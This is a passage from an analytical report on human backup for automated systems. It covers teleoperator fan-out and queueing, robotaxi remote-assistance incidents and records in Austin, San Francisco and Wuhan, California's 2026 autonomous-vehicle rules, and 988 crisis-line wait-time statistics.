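Robotics researchers approach the same problem from the side of the individual operator. They call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it each time it needs help. In the surge example, a vehicle that needs 30 seconds of help after every 30 minutes of driving has a fan-out of 61, which drops to 11 in the storm.

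Fan-out is an upper limit on how many vehicles one operator can handle, and a sensible staffing plan would assign fewer. An operator with 61 such vehicles would have no spare time, and vehicles would queue whenever two needed help at once. Cummings and Mitchell likewise argued that capacity predictions must include waiting time.

Experiments suggest that an operator can handle fewer machines when they also have to watch them. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early experiments by Olsen and Wood that found diminishing returns beyond about eight simulated robots, although the limit probably depended heavily on the task. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people watched between three and nine simulated vehicles in a copy of suburban Coventry. They only had to spot vehicles in trouble and pass them to a separate operator.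 Situation awareness was best with five vehicles and monitoring was best with five to seven, though people could cope with nine for a short time. People with only three vehicles tended to micromanage and often called for unnecessary takeovers.

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones through a mixed-reality headset that displayed the fleet above a miniature city. The pilots kept good situation awareness with five to ten drones. With more than ten, they stopped following the whole fleet and reacted to alerts instead. Six people are too few to fix the limit precisely, but the range is close to the one from Coventry.

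These limits of five to ten are compatible with a ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant, because the assistants in the surge example only answer requests, and nobody watches a vehicle between requests. That arrangement depends on the vehicle recognising that it needs help. A company that wants people to catch the mistakes a vehicle doesn't notice would need several times as many staff. It might also need separate staff for helping individual vehicles and for overseeing the fleet. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites an argument that one person can't do both at once, because building situation awareness takes too much attention.

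### Ways to shorten the wait

Pooling is usually the cheapest remedy. If ten services with four counsellors each merged into one team of 40, the mean wait would fall from 11 minutes to 14 seconds with no extra staff. If they stayed separate, they would need 70 counsellors in total to match that. But a merged team must train and equip everyone to take any request, which is hard when callers speak different languages or companies use different software. Hampshire and colleagues expect that separate company centres for driverless vehicles would need more staff than a national one, and would need common standards to work together at all. Pooling helps little when the same event affects the whole pool, though a team that covers several regions can handle a storm in one of them.

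Reserves add people only when demand rises. In the storm example, the work would occupy 161 assistants if no vehicle had to wait, so the company would need more than 90 extra people. It would need them quickly, because the queue would grow by roughly 200 vehicles a minute at first. If reserves took 15 minutes to log on, most of the queue would already have formed, and those who had just woken might still be groggy. The company also has to pay reserves to be available on days when they aren't needed. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* studies a cheaper version, in which a call centre sends overflow to an outside provider once its queue reaches a set length. This works if the provider has people free, which is less likely if it serves other customers caught in the same storm.

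A priority queue shortens the wait for urgent requests by lengthening it for the rest. During the storm, an assistant becomes free about every 0.4 seconds, so if a tenth of requests were urgent, assistants could answer those almost at once, while the others would wait about 10 minutes instead of 9. The method works less well for a small team with long calls. With four counsellors and a tenth of callers marked urgent, an urgent caller would still wait 2.4 minutes on average, because all four counsellors may be on calls.

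A person or a system also has to judge urgency correctly, because a vehicle scored too low would go to the back of a long queue. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to score the urgency of each vehicle's planned movement from 0 to 10 and to describe the scene for the operator. On recorded driving scenes, with some deliberately flawed plans added, its rate of intervention failures was 19.9% lower than that of a general-purpose model given a text description.

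The description may help as much as the score, because handling time includes the time an operator takes to work out what is going on after switching to a new vehicle. If assistants in the storm example needed 15 seconds per request instead of 30, the wait would fall from 9 minutes to a little over one. But the assistants might save that time by skipping checks, which would be dangerous.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models AI systems that refer cases to busy people. It assumes that those people are always accurate and leaves for future research the possibility that they tire and make more mistakes as the backlog grows.

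A company can also keep waits short in the storm by limiting its fleet. With the same β of 1.41 as the large telephone service, 70 assistants could support only about 1,100 vehicles instead of 3,000. On ordinary days those assistants would be busy about a quarter of the time. The limit protects only against surges no worse than the one the company planned for.

Reducing the number of requests costs less, as long as the requests removed were unnecessary. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that a visual alert reduced needless human intervention in an automated vehicle. For AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the workload exceeded that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules could handle low-risk, easily reversed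 actions, while people review the serious ones. The framework also recommends adding known errors to the queue to check that reviewers catch them, since a reviewer could keep the queue short by approving everything.

If the machine can wait safely, a long queue causes delay rather than harm. An AI agent can often hold an action until someone approves it, and *SARC* proposes refusing the action by default when approval would come too late. A driverless vehicle can stop, but a 9-minute wait that would be an inconvenience in a parking bay could block an ambulance at a junction. In the storm example, nearly 1,300 vehicles would be waiting at once. A caller in crisis cannot wait safely, so a crisis line needs enough people free to answer.

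## Records and incidents from robotaxi remote assistance

Until 2026, robotaxi companies published little about how well their remote assistance worked. In February of that year, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about it. Their replies describe how remote assistance is supposed to work but give few figures on how often or how quickly people respond. Most of the evidence on how it fails comes from incidents in Austin, San Francisco and Wuhan.

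### How a driverless car requests help

A driverless vehicle requests remote help when it meets something its software can't interpret confidently, such as an unusual road closure. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the help Aurora's driverless trucks receive with the advice a dispatcher gives a human driver. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that its car typically stops first, then sends the assistant details of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. If advice doesn't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

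Assistants rely on the car's sensors. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, they can see and hear what the sensors pick up, and they can see the car's planned next action. Motional's assistants see only the outside of the car.

Waymo passes each request to an available assistant trained for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether anyone is still in the car. Others require the assistant to suggest a path around an obstacle. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US transport safety board.

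Most of the companies don't let remote assistants steer or brake. Tesla does, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

What a vehicle does while it waits for remote assistance depends on the company and the situation. Waymo wrote in its reply to Markey that its cars stay in control and keep working on the problem, and that they resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly. If nobody responds to an Aurora truck, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

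The companies also told Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

### Link delay, waiting time and answering time

Markey asked how long a person took, on average and at worst, to begin dealing with a request. Most of the figures he received were for link delay, which is how long a message takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Link delay doesn't include the wait for an assistant to begin, or the time the assistant then needs to understand the scene and reply.

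The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Usual one-way link delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US assistants | 150 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not given |
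| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office warned that these differences could be dangerous, citing research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving unsafe. Such delays would matter for someone steering remotely, since a car at 35 mph travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, but much less for someone advising a stopped car that checks its surroundings again before it moves. Markey's office acknowledged that no research or federal standard had established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

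Waiting for an assistant and getting an answer probably take far longer than the link delay. Waymo told Markey that the average time from a car's request to the assistant's advice, including the link delay and the assistant's work, was "a matter of seconds". It didn't give an exact average or a worst case. If the average is ten seconds, the half-second round trip to an assistant abroad is a twentieth of the total.

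The average may also leave out many requests. If a car resolves the problem itself after 20 seconds, before anyone gives advice, there may be no response time to record. This matters less than a call center leaving out callers who hang up, because the car no longer needs an answer.

### What the companies withheld

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its assistants step in. Waymo called the figure confidential and said the raw number of requests was not material to understanding how well its cars drive, partly because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility argued that publishing the numbers could mislead people because companies measure them differently.

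Markey's office wanted the number because it would help show how autonomous the cars are. It is also the arrival rate that the staffing formulas need.

Waymo declined to give Markey a ratio of assistants to vehicles, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The storm example used this team size. Each assistant may cover fewer vehicles than these figures imply, because some vehicles are always parked or charging, or more, because the 70 include the team that handles collisions.

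The published figures give a rough upper limit on how much help the cars receive. With 70 people on duty at all times, the team works 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars were making about 400,000 trips and covering about 4 million miles a week, so the team had at most 1.8 minutes per trip. If each request took 30 seconds, assistants working without a pause could have answered one request for every 2.8 miles driven. The actual rate must be well below that if waits are usually short, but how far below can't be calculated from these figures.

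The companies have better data than this. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and Motional judges its assistants partly on how long they take to connect to a car and resolve the request.

None of the replies gives response times at night, though several describe night work. One of Waymo's example shifts runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., and Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's assistants work only in the daytime, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, where it is daytime during much of the American night, so Waymo could send them many of its night requests, but it didn't tell Markey whether it does. The American team would still handle the most complex cases, so some of its members must work at night.

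Zoox described the clearest plan for a surge in requests. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre or offers fewer robotaxis. Reducing the number of cars limits new requests but can't immediately help cars already waiting.

### Wrong advice about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended while it picked up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the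 bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

The assistant probably had a US driving licence, which Markey's office had asked about, because Waymo's assistants without one work abroad and this one was in Michigan. The office also asked about an outdated picture from a slow link, which is unlikely to explain the assistant's answer. The bus's signals were on before the car sent its question and stayed on after the assistant answered, so a picture a fraction of a second old should also have shown them on. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account.

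The incident also shows a weakness in the assurance that cars will reject bad advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because it couldn't resolve the situation itself. In this case, the car had already taken the safe action by stopping, and the human's answer set it moving again.

A second opinion might have prevented this mistake, but having more assistants would not necessarily have done so. Getting a second opinion would have taken longer, though a car that has already stopped for a school bus can usually wait. The incident doesn't show how often assistants give wrong answers, because Waymo hasn't published how many questions they answer.

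### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and in some cases to ask a remote assistant for confirmation, a precaution from the early days of the service. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, this approach had worked during smaller power cuts.

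This time, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and their requests for confirmation came in a surge like the one in the storm example. A backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer, adding to the congestion.

City officials urged residents to stay off the streets so that emergency crews could get through. Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

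The consequences became clearer at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 instances, and first responders did so in at least two of them.

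City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to emergency services and other city staff, in one case taking almost an hour. Waymo said the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. The same surge could therefore leave a car stuck in the road and delay a firefighter who needed it moved. A separate hotline team would have prevented this delay, provided it had the authority and tools to move cars.

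Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many vehicles it had per assistant, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. The typical and longest waits for an assistant that day are therefore unknown, because neither the ambulance's 40 minutes nor the hour-long response measures how long a car waited for one.

#### How many cars stalled

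The published accounts of how many cars stalled are hard to reconcile. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 robotaxis but does not explain how they were counted. Waymo's account gives no total. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, states that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot.

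Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. In each of the 63 retrievals, someone had to go to the car, whereas other cars could stall at an intersection, get an answer from remote assistance and drive on. If the two figures cover the same events, about 4% of stalls ended in a retrieval. The legislators' briefing could then be right about most of the stalled cars, but hardly about the ones that had to be retrieved.

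The larger figure, 1,500, may count stalls rather than separate cars. Ten days before the power cut, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, which suggests the approximate size of its fleet across all its cities. If 1,500 different cars stalled, about half the fleet would have had to be in San Francisco and get stuck on the same day. It seems more plausible that fewer cars each stalled several times, but only Waymo's records could confirm this.

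#### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, with less need for confirmation. At the hearing it also described a system for handling the most urgent problems first and more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline.

The change is risky if some of the confirmations were necessary. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually manage a dark signal, but Waymo hasn't disclosed how many crossings involved human help or how often an assistant corrected the car. The change also addresses only one cause of requests. A flood, an earthquake or a faulty map could lead cars across the whole fleet to request help with a different problem.

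### The Wuhan failure

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Some calls for help failed, and people waited a long time for assistance.

In San Francisco the cars still worked, and many could continue once someone responded to their requests for help. They stayed in the road in large part because too few requests were answered. In Wuhan the vehicles failed first, and then so many people needed help that the support staff were overwhelmed. More staff could have answered calls sooner and told passengers what to do, but they could not have restarted the disabled cars by answering calls.

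The two failures therefore need different preparations. A company can reduce the risk of a repeat of the San Francisco failure by cutting confirmation requests or having more assistants available. To prepare for a fault in the vehicles, it needs a way for them to reach a safe place without the failed part, and enough people nearby to collect those that can't. Having assistance centres in several places, as Waymo and Zoox do, helps if one centre loses its connection, but not if the cars stop working.

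The Wuhan incident is also a reason to judge human backup by how quickly someone answers passengers in stopped cars, as well as by how quickly assistants answer the cars. A fleet-wide failure increases both kinds of request at the same time.

### Ordinary days

These incidents became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how remote assistance performs on an ordinary day. Waymo's cars were making about 400,000 trips a week in early 2026. One wrong answer in Austin could represent an error rate of one in a thousand or one in ten million, depending on how many requests for help those trips generated. The San Francisco backlog doesn't contradict Waymo's claim that assistants respond within seconds on average, because one very bad day barely changes a yearly average.

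Waymo told Markey that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance in 2025, including a visit of several days to one of its centres. The auditors assessed training and working practices and confirmed that both followed the industry's guidance. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't include response times.

The briefing for California's legislators quotes a 2023 letter from SFCTA about driverless cars that had stopped unexpectedly in traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. SFCTA thought the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came late at night, when few people were around to notice. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that night-time support works. The letter was written nearly three years before the power cut and concerned earlier versions of the technology, so it is a poor guide to current performance.

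### California's 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. The rules set time limits for responding to emergency services but none for responding to the cars.

The limits are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, in the article on testing. From 1 July 2026, a company applying for a permit to test light vehicles without a driver, or to renew or change one, must certify that:

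- It has a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever its vehicles are on public roads, with enough staff to pick up calls within 30 seconds.
- An official near the vehicle can reach remote staff through a two-way voice device within 30 seconds.
- The remote staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

The company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, which marks a zone that officials need kept clear. The California DMV's announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the 30-second and two-minute limits as duties of driverless vehicle companies in general.

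The 30-second limit is stricter than a limit on the average wait, because it has no exemption for a share of calls or for disasters. Whoever answers must also have situation awareness of the vehicle, which should rule out a receptionist who only takes messages. But the limit covers only the time to reach a person, who then has to find the right vehicle and get it moving. The rule sets no deadline for those steps. In San Francisco, an answer within 30 seconds instead of almost an hour would have been a great improvement, but it wouldn't by itself have freed the ambulance.

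The two-minute limit similarly applies to when the company sends the direction to its fleet, not when the last car leaves. A working car might then leave promptly, but one that has stalled while waiting for an assistant might not.

For remote assistance itself, the rules set no minimum standard but require companies to disclose their practices to the regulator. A company can choose how many assistants to have available, but it must describe how it decides that number and how it assigns requests. Its safety case, the argument and evidence that its vehicles are safe enough, must describe response times and give the average and maximum link delays. The DMV should therefore receive some of the information Markey couldn't get, though the public may not see it because companies can redact confidential business information.

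Assistants must have training for each type of request they handle and hold a valid driving licence, though the text doesn't specify a US one. The rules require a company to assess the risk of fatigue among remote drivers, who steer or brake from a distance, but the section on assistants has no such requirement. The experiments on sleep loss suggest that an assistant who answers questions all night could also make mistakes because of tiredness.

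#### New records of stopped cars

Companies will also have to send the DMV monthly reports of immobilisations, including how many minutes each vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. According to the legislators' briefing, the DMV had previously learned of such cases only from social media and the news.

These reports could provide the first regular evidence of how long the worst cases last. They may still miss many slow responses, because the rules count a stop in a traffic lane as an immobilisation only if someone then has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 15 minutes for an assistant's answer and then drives itself away doesn't seem to qualify. If so, the reports for a day like 20 December would include the 63 retrievals but leave out most of the 1,500 stalls.

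The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, has a looser standard, requiring a "timely and complete response" to passengers who contact the company during a ride. In May 2026 its staff asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. The commission approved Waymo's wider service in August (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). San Diego's transit agency, citing the San Francisco power cut, had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, but the staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review.

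### The freeway restrictions of November 2026

The new rules also let the DMV restrict where a company operates without suspending its whole permit. On 11 November 2026 it used this power to bar Waymo's commercial service and driverless testing from California's freeways, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had been available, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

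Two incidents came just before the restriction. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and a pattern of cars entering construction zones, which earlier fixes had not stopped. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled its cars over the same problem.

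These incidents provide little evidence about how quickly people respond. The DMV wants proof that the driving system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. If a car doesn't recognise a closed road, it may not send a request. This is similar to what happened with the Level 2 cars in the crash files, except that a robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat to notice the problem.

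One earlier case may have involved a remote worker. SFist (2026) reported that a passenger posted a video in May that showed a remote operator taking over before the car drove through traffic cones. The video doesn't establish what the operator did, and Waymo had told Markey in February that its staff don't drive cars remotely, so the operator may only have given advice.

Even a remote assistant who responds quickly would have little time to help a car on a freeway. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so if it requested help at the first cone of a closure, it might be well inside the closure before it got an answer. Waymo says remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. When a car meets a hazard at that speed, it has to slow down or stop safely before anyone answers.

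## Service records from crisis lines

Crisis lines connect people in acute distress with a counsellor by phone, text or online chat. Many automated services, including AI chatbots, refer people in danger to these lines instead of employing their own counsellors, so how soon those people reach a human depends on how quickly the line answers. Unlike robotaxi companies, the main US line publishes its wait times every month.

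Most people who contact a crisis line do so without being sent by an automated system. Published wait times also start only once someone has made contact, so they leave out people who see the number on a screen and never dial it.

### How a contact reaches a counsellor

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a free US service that adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. More than 200 independent local centres answer its calls, texts and chats. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health runs the network, and the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) oversees it. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the fullest account of the Lifeline's performance. It covers 19.1 million contacts from July 2022 to September 2025.

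Callers first choose a service from a menu, such as local support, Spanish-language support or the separate line for veterans. SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* explains that the waiting time begins after this choice. The network then sends the call to a centre near the caller. If nobody there answers within about two minutes, the call overflows to a national backup centre. Texts and chats overflow after five minutes.

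Officials told GAO that these limits balance a short wait against the benefits of a local answer. Local counsellors know which clinics and mobile crisis teams are nearby, while national ones have limited information about them. England's NHS also favours local staff, with a mental health option on its 111 line that connects callers to a crisis service in their area.

The national figures for calls passed to backup centres include the time spent waiting for a local counsellor. Backup centres answered calls after an average total wait of between 1 minute 25 seconds and 2 minutes 28 seconds, depending on the month. Some of those averages are below the usual two-minute limit for local waits, so some calls must have reached the backup centres sooner, perhaps from places with no local centre.

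Spanish speakers have no such backup, because the national backup centres work only in English. They wait in the queue until a Spanish-speaking counsellor answers or they give up. In September 2025 counsellors answered about 84% of calls to the Spanish service, compared with 90% of all calls. In the worst month, people who texted in Spanish waited more than 10 minutes on average.

### Calls and texts

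Between July 2022 and September 2025, monthly calls to the telephone service rose by 87%, from about 246,000 to 460,000, while the answer rate rose from 83% to 90%. The average wait was between 31 and 39 seconds in every month. Centres must have added a lot of counsellor time to keep up.

Waits for texts varied far more, with the monthly average ranging from 44 seconds to almost 13 minutes. The average for chats ranged from 27 seconds to almost 5 minutes. Texting is newer to the network, and many local centres were still building up staff for it. Only 18 states and territories had local text and chat services in July 2022, compared with 44 by September 2025.

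Texts also take much longer to handle, because people pause between messages. The average conversation in September 2025 lasted about 53 minutes by text, 30 by chat and 14 by phone. Counsellors answered about 113,000 texts and 412,000 calls that month. At those average lengths, that comes to roughly 100,000 hours of text conversations and 96,000 hours of calls. Staff spent fewer hours than that on texts, since some counsellors handle more than one conversation at once, but planning by the number of contacts alone would still badly underestimate the work texts require.

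### The text surge of 2024

The monthly figures that GAO published follow the text service into a surge and out again.

| Month | Texts | Average wait, answered texts | Texters who disconnected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 79,931 | 52 s | 0.03% |
| May 2024 | 98,393 | 3 min 55 s | 3% |
| June 2024 | 139,658 | 12 min 47 s | 17% |
| July 2024 | 155,457 | 12 min 5 s | 18% |
| August 2024 | 105,820 | 3 min 30 s | 4% |
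| December 2024 | 101,595 | 1 min 35 s | 0.9% |
| September 2025 | 119,747 | 9 min 8 s | 5% |

In March 2024, 20 texters disconnected before a counsellor answered, compared with almost 28,000 in July. Counsellors answered 60% more texts in July than in March, but the number of texts rose by 94%. Nearly half of all unanswered texts in the 39 months the audit covered came in June and July 2024.

SAMHSA officials attributed the surge mainly to outside advertising campaigns and improvements that made the service easier to use. A company that starts showing a crisis line's number to millions of users could cause a similar surge, so the line would need advance notice to have enough counsellors ready.

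The average wait was more than twice as long in September 2025 as in June 2025, even though fewer texts came in. Officials attributed that summer's slower answers to longer conversations as well as higher volume.

Officials in ten of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed also listed events that may have increased demand, such as natural disasters, public health emergencies and widely reported suicides. Such a surge may last only a few days, which makes it hard to find in monthly averages, but the steady averages for calls do limit how long callers could have waited during one. Suppose that news of a suicide doubled calls for two days in a 30-day month, so that those two days supplied an eighth of the month's calls. If callers waited 31 seconds on other days and 5 minutes on those two, the month's average would be about 65 seconds, well above the highest on record, 39 seconds.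 For the average to stay within 39 seconds, the callers who got through on the busy days could have waited no more than about a minute and a half on average.

This reasoning applies only to answered calls across the whole country. A surge in one state, or one that lasted a few hours, could have caused long waits without noticeably changing the national average.

### How overflow and hang-ups change the figures

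In September 2025, texters waited an average of 28 seconds for a reply in the median state, but 9 minutes 8 seconds across the network. The figures differ because a state's average covers only the texts that its own counsellors answered, so anyone who waited five minutes and was then passed to the national backup is usually left out. The backup handled more than half of the texts answered that month. No state's own average was much above five minutes, so given the network's average, people answered by the backup must have waited about 12 minutes or more on average.

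A state answer rate can make a service look worse than it was for the people using it. GAO's *National Suicide Prevention Hotline (988 Lifeline) Response Rates by State* explains that these rates don't count contacts that the national backup answered. In September 2025, they ranged from 57% to 100% for calls and from about 6% to 95% for texts. Most unanswered texts in the state with the 6% rate would have gone on to the backup, so a texter there did not have a 94% chance of reaching nobody.

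The 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) gives call outcomes for 54 states and territories, which add up to about 500,000 calls. Local counsellors answered 86% of these calls, callers disconnected first in about 9%, and just under 5% overflowed to the national backup.

| July 2026 | Calls | Answered in state | Disconnected first | Sent to backup | Average wait, answered in state |
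|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 2,251 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.5 s |
| Georgia | 13,161 | 86% | 10% | 4% | 19.5 s |
| California | 55,903 | 84% | 10% | 6% | 30.4 s |
| Florida | 20,519 | 73% | 12% | 15% | 28.0 s |
| Texas | 30,777 | 68% | 19% | 13% | 49.2 s |

Texas had the lowest answer rate of any state, although the Northern Mariana Islands answered only 10 of 23 calls. Florida's rate was only five percentage points higher, but its callers were much less likely to hang up. Only 21 of the 54 states and territories answered at least 90% of calls, the industry's unofficial target according to KFF Health News' *When Suicidal Calls Come In, Who Answers?*

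Mississippi's calls would occupy one counsellor only about a third of the time. To answer them in 1.5 seconds, the state needs either several people who are usually free or counsellors who do other work between calls.

The 988 Lifeline calculates average waits from answered contacts only, so its July 2024 average of 12 minutes excludes the 18% of texters who gave up.

The number of disconnected contacts is an imperfect measure of unmet need, however. Some people change their minds or lose their connection. Officials in one state told GAO that a few people may call hundreds of times a week, often hanging up until they reach a counsellor they like. Others may hang up, try again and get through. About 76,000 calls, texts and chats ended without an answer in September 2025, but fewer people than that must have gone without help that month.

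People seem more willing to wait for a reply by text than by phone. In one month, when the average wait was 34 seconds for calls and 9 minutes for texts, about 10% of callers and 5% of texters disconnected. Texters can put the phone down while they wait instead of staying on the line, so a low abandonment rate is weaker evidence of fast service for texts than for calls.

State records also don't always match national ones, because centres set up their systems differently and use different definitions. Officials in seven of the 11 states and territories said their own figures differed from the network's.

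### Georgia changes its definition

Georgia pays Carelon Behavioral Health, part of the insurer Elevance Health, $17 million a year to run its crisis lines. According to KFF Health News, performance fell sharply after Carelon dropped a subcontractor that managed the staffing. Counsellors in Georgia had been answering more than 80% of the state's 988 calls, but the share fell to 73% in March 2025 and 62% in April.

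Georgia's rules allowed no more than 3% of callers to disconnect before someone answered. The head of the state's behavioural health department wrote to Carelon that the rate was 18%. The state then narrowed its definition, excluding callers who disconnected within 30 seconds of being put on hold and calls that overflowed to the national backup. This lowered the reported rate without counsellors answering more calls.

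Each change is defensible on its own. Someone who hangs up after five seconds may have misdialled, and a caller who reaches a national counsellor has been answered. The old limit was also very strict, since about 10% of callers across the national network disconnect. But a 30-second cut-off excludes many real waits, because calls to this line typically take about that long to answer. The state also changed the definition during the failure, which made it harder to tell how much of the later improvement was real.

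The national network's figures don't have this problem because its definition didn't change when Georgia's did. In those figures, the state's answer rate was 72% in October and 79% in December. Carelon called the change of contractor "necessary" and said it was hiring more staff. The rate had reached 86% by July 2026, so service recovered, but it took more than a year. By the network's count, about 10% of Georgia's callers still disconnected before anyone answered.

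Carelon pointed out that overflow protected many callers during the failure. But it also sent their calls to the national backup, which could not have absorbed many such failures at once. In June 2024, texts exceeded what the backup could take.

### What the figures say about night

SAMHSA officials told GAO that some states don't offer local text and chat services around the clock, so the network relies more on national backup when those services are closed. The gaps are presumably mostly at night. The hours also make recruitment harder. Officials in one state said that losing federal money would force their centre to cut its hours and phase out texts and chats.

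The 988 Lifeline's state reports give one average wait per state per month, and GAO's analysis also uses monthly figures. Neither breaks waits down by hour, so long overnight waits can easily go unnoticed. If a tenth of callers phoned between midnight and 6 a.m. and waited two minutes each, while everyone else waited 24 seconds, the average would be about 34 seconds, the same as the network's actual average for September 2025.

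The network has the data to calculate night-time waits. It records when each caller dialled, and centres can see waits and answer rates in near real time on a shared dashboard. One state uses forecasts from the system to schedule more counsellors when it expects more calls. The network could therefore publish a table of waits by hour without taking any new measurements.

A company that sends users to 988 at 3 a.m. can't tell from these monthly figures how long those users will wait. But it can conclude that texting is riskier than calling, because when a text service closes overnight, all its texts go to a backup whose average wait exceeded 21 minutes in its worst month.

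### Too few counsellors

Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (2026) surveyed centre leaders for *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. Leaders of 159 centres took part, about 77% of the total, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *988 Call Centers Report Staffing, Recruitment Challenges* (2026). Of these leaders, 71% said their centre was understaffed, 80% had difficulty recruiting staff, 79% had difficulty keeping them and 89% had difficulty getting the money to hire.

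Using volunteers and offering remote work seemed to help centres recruit. Of the centres with only paid staff, 86% reported difficulty recruiting, compared with 66% of those that used some volunteers. Of the centres that offered remote work, 76% reported difficulty, compared with 89% of those that didn't. Centres choose these arrangements themselves, so other differences between them could explain the gaps.

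Leaders have a reason to report staff shortages, since their answers may influence funding, but the text figures support their reports. The short average wait for calls doesn't contradict them, because an understaffed centre can still have a short average if its unanswered calls overflow elsewhere. Providers in California reported that more than half of crisis chats and texts went to other states in one year because the state had too few counsellors, according to NAMI California (2026), a mental health advocacy group.

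KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that 988 contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. Despite the increase, states were answering more of their own calls.

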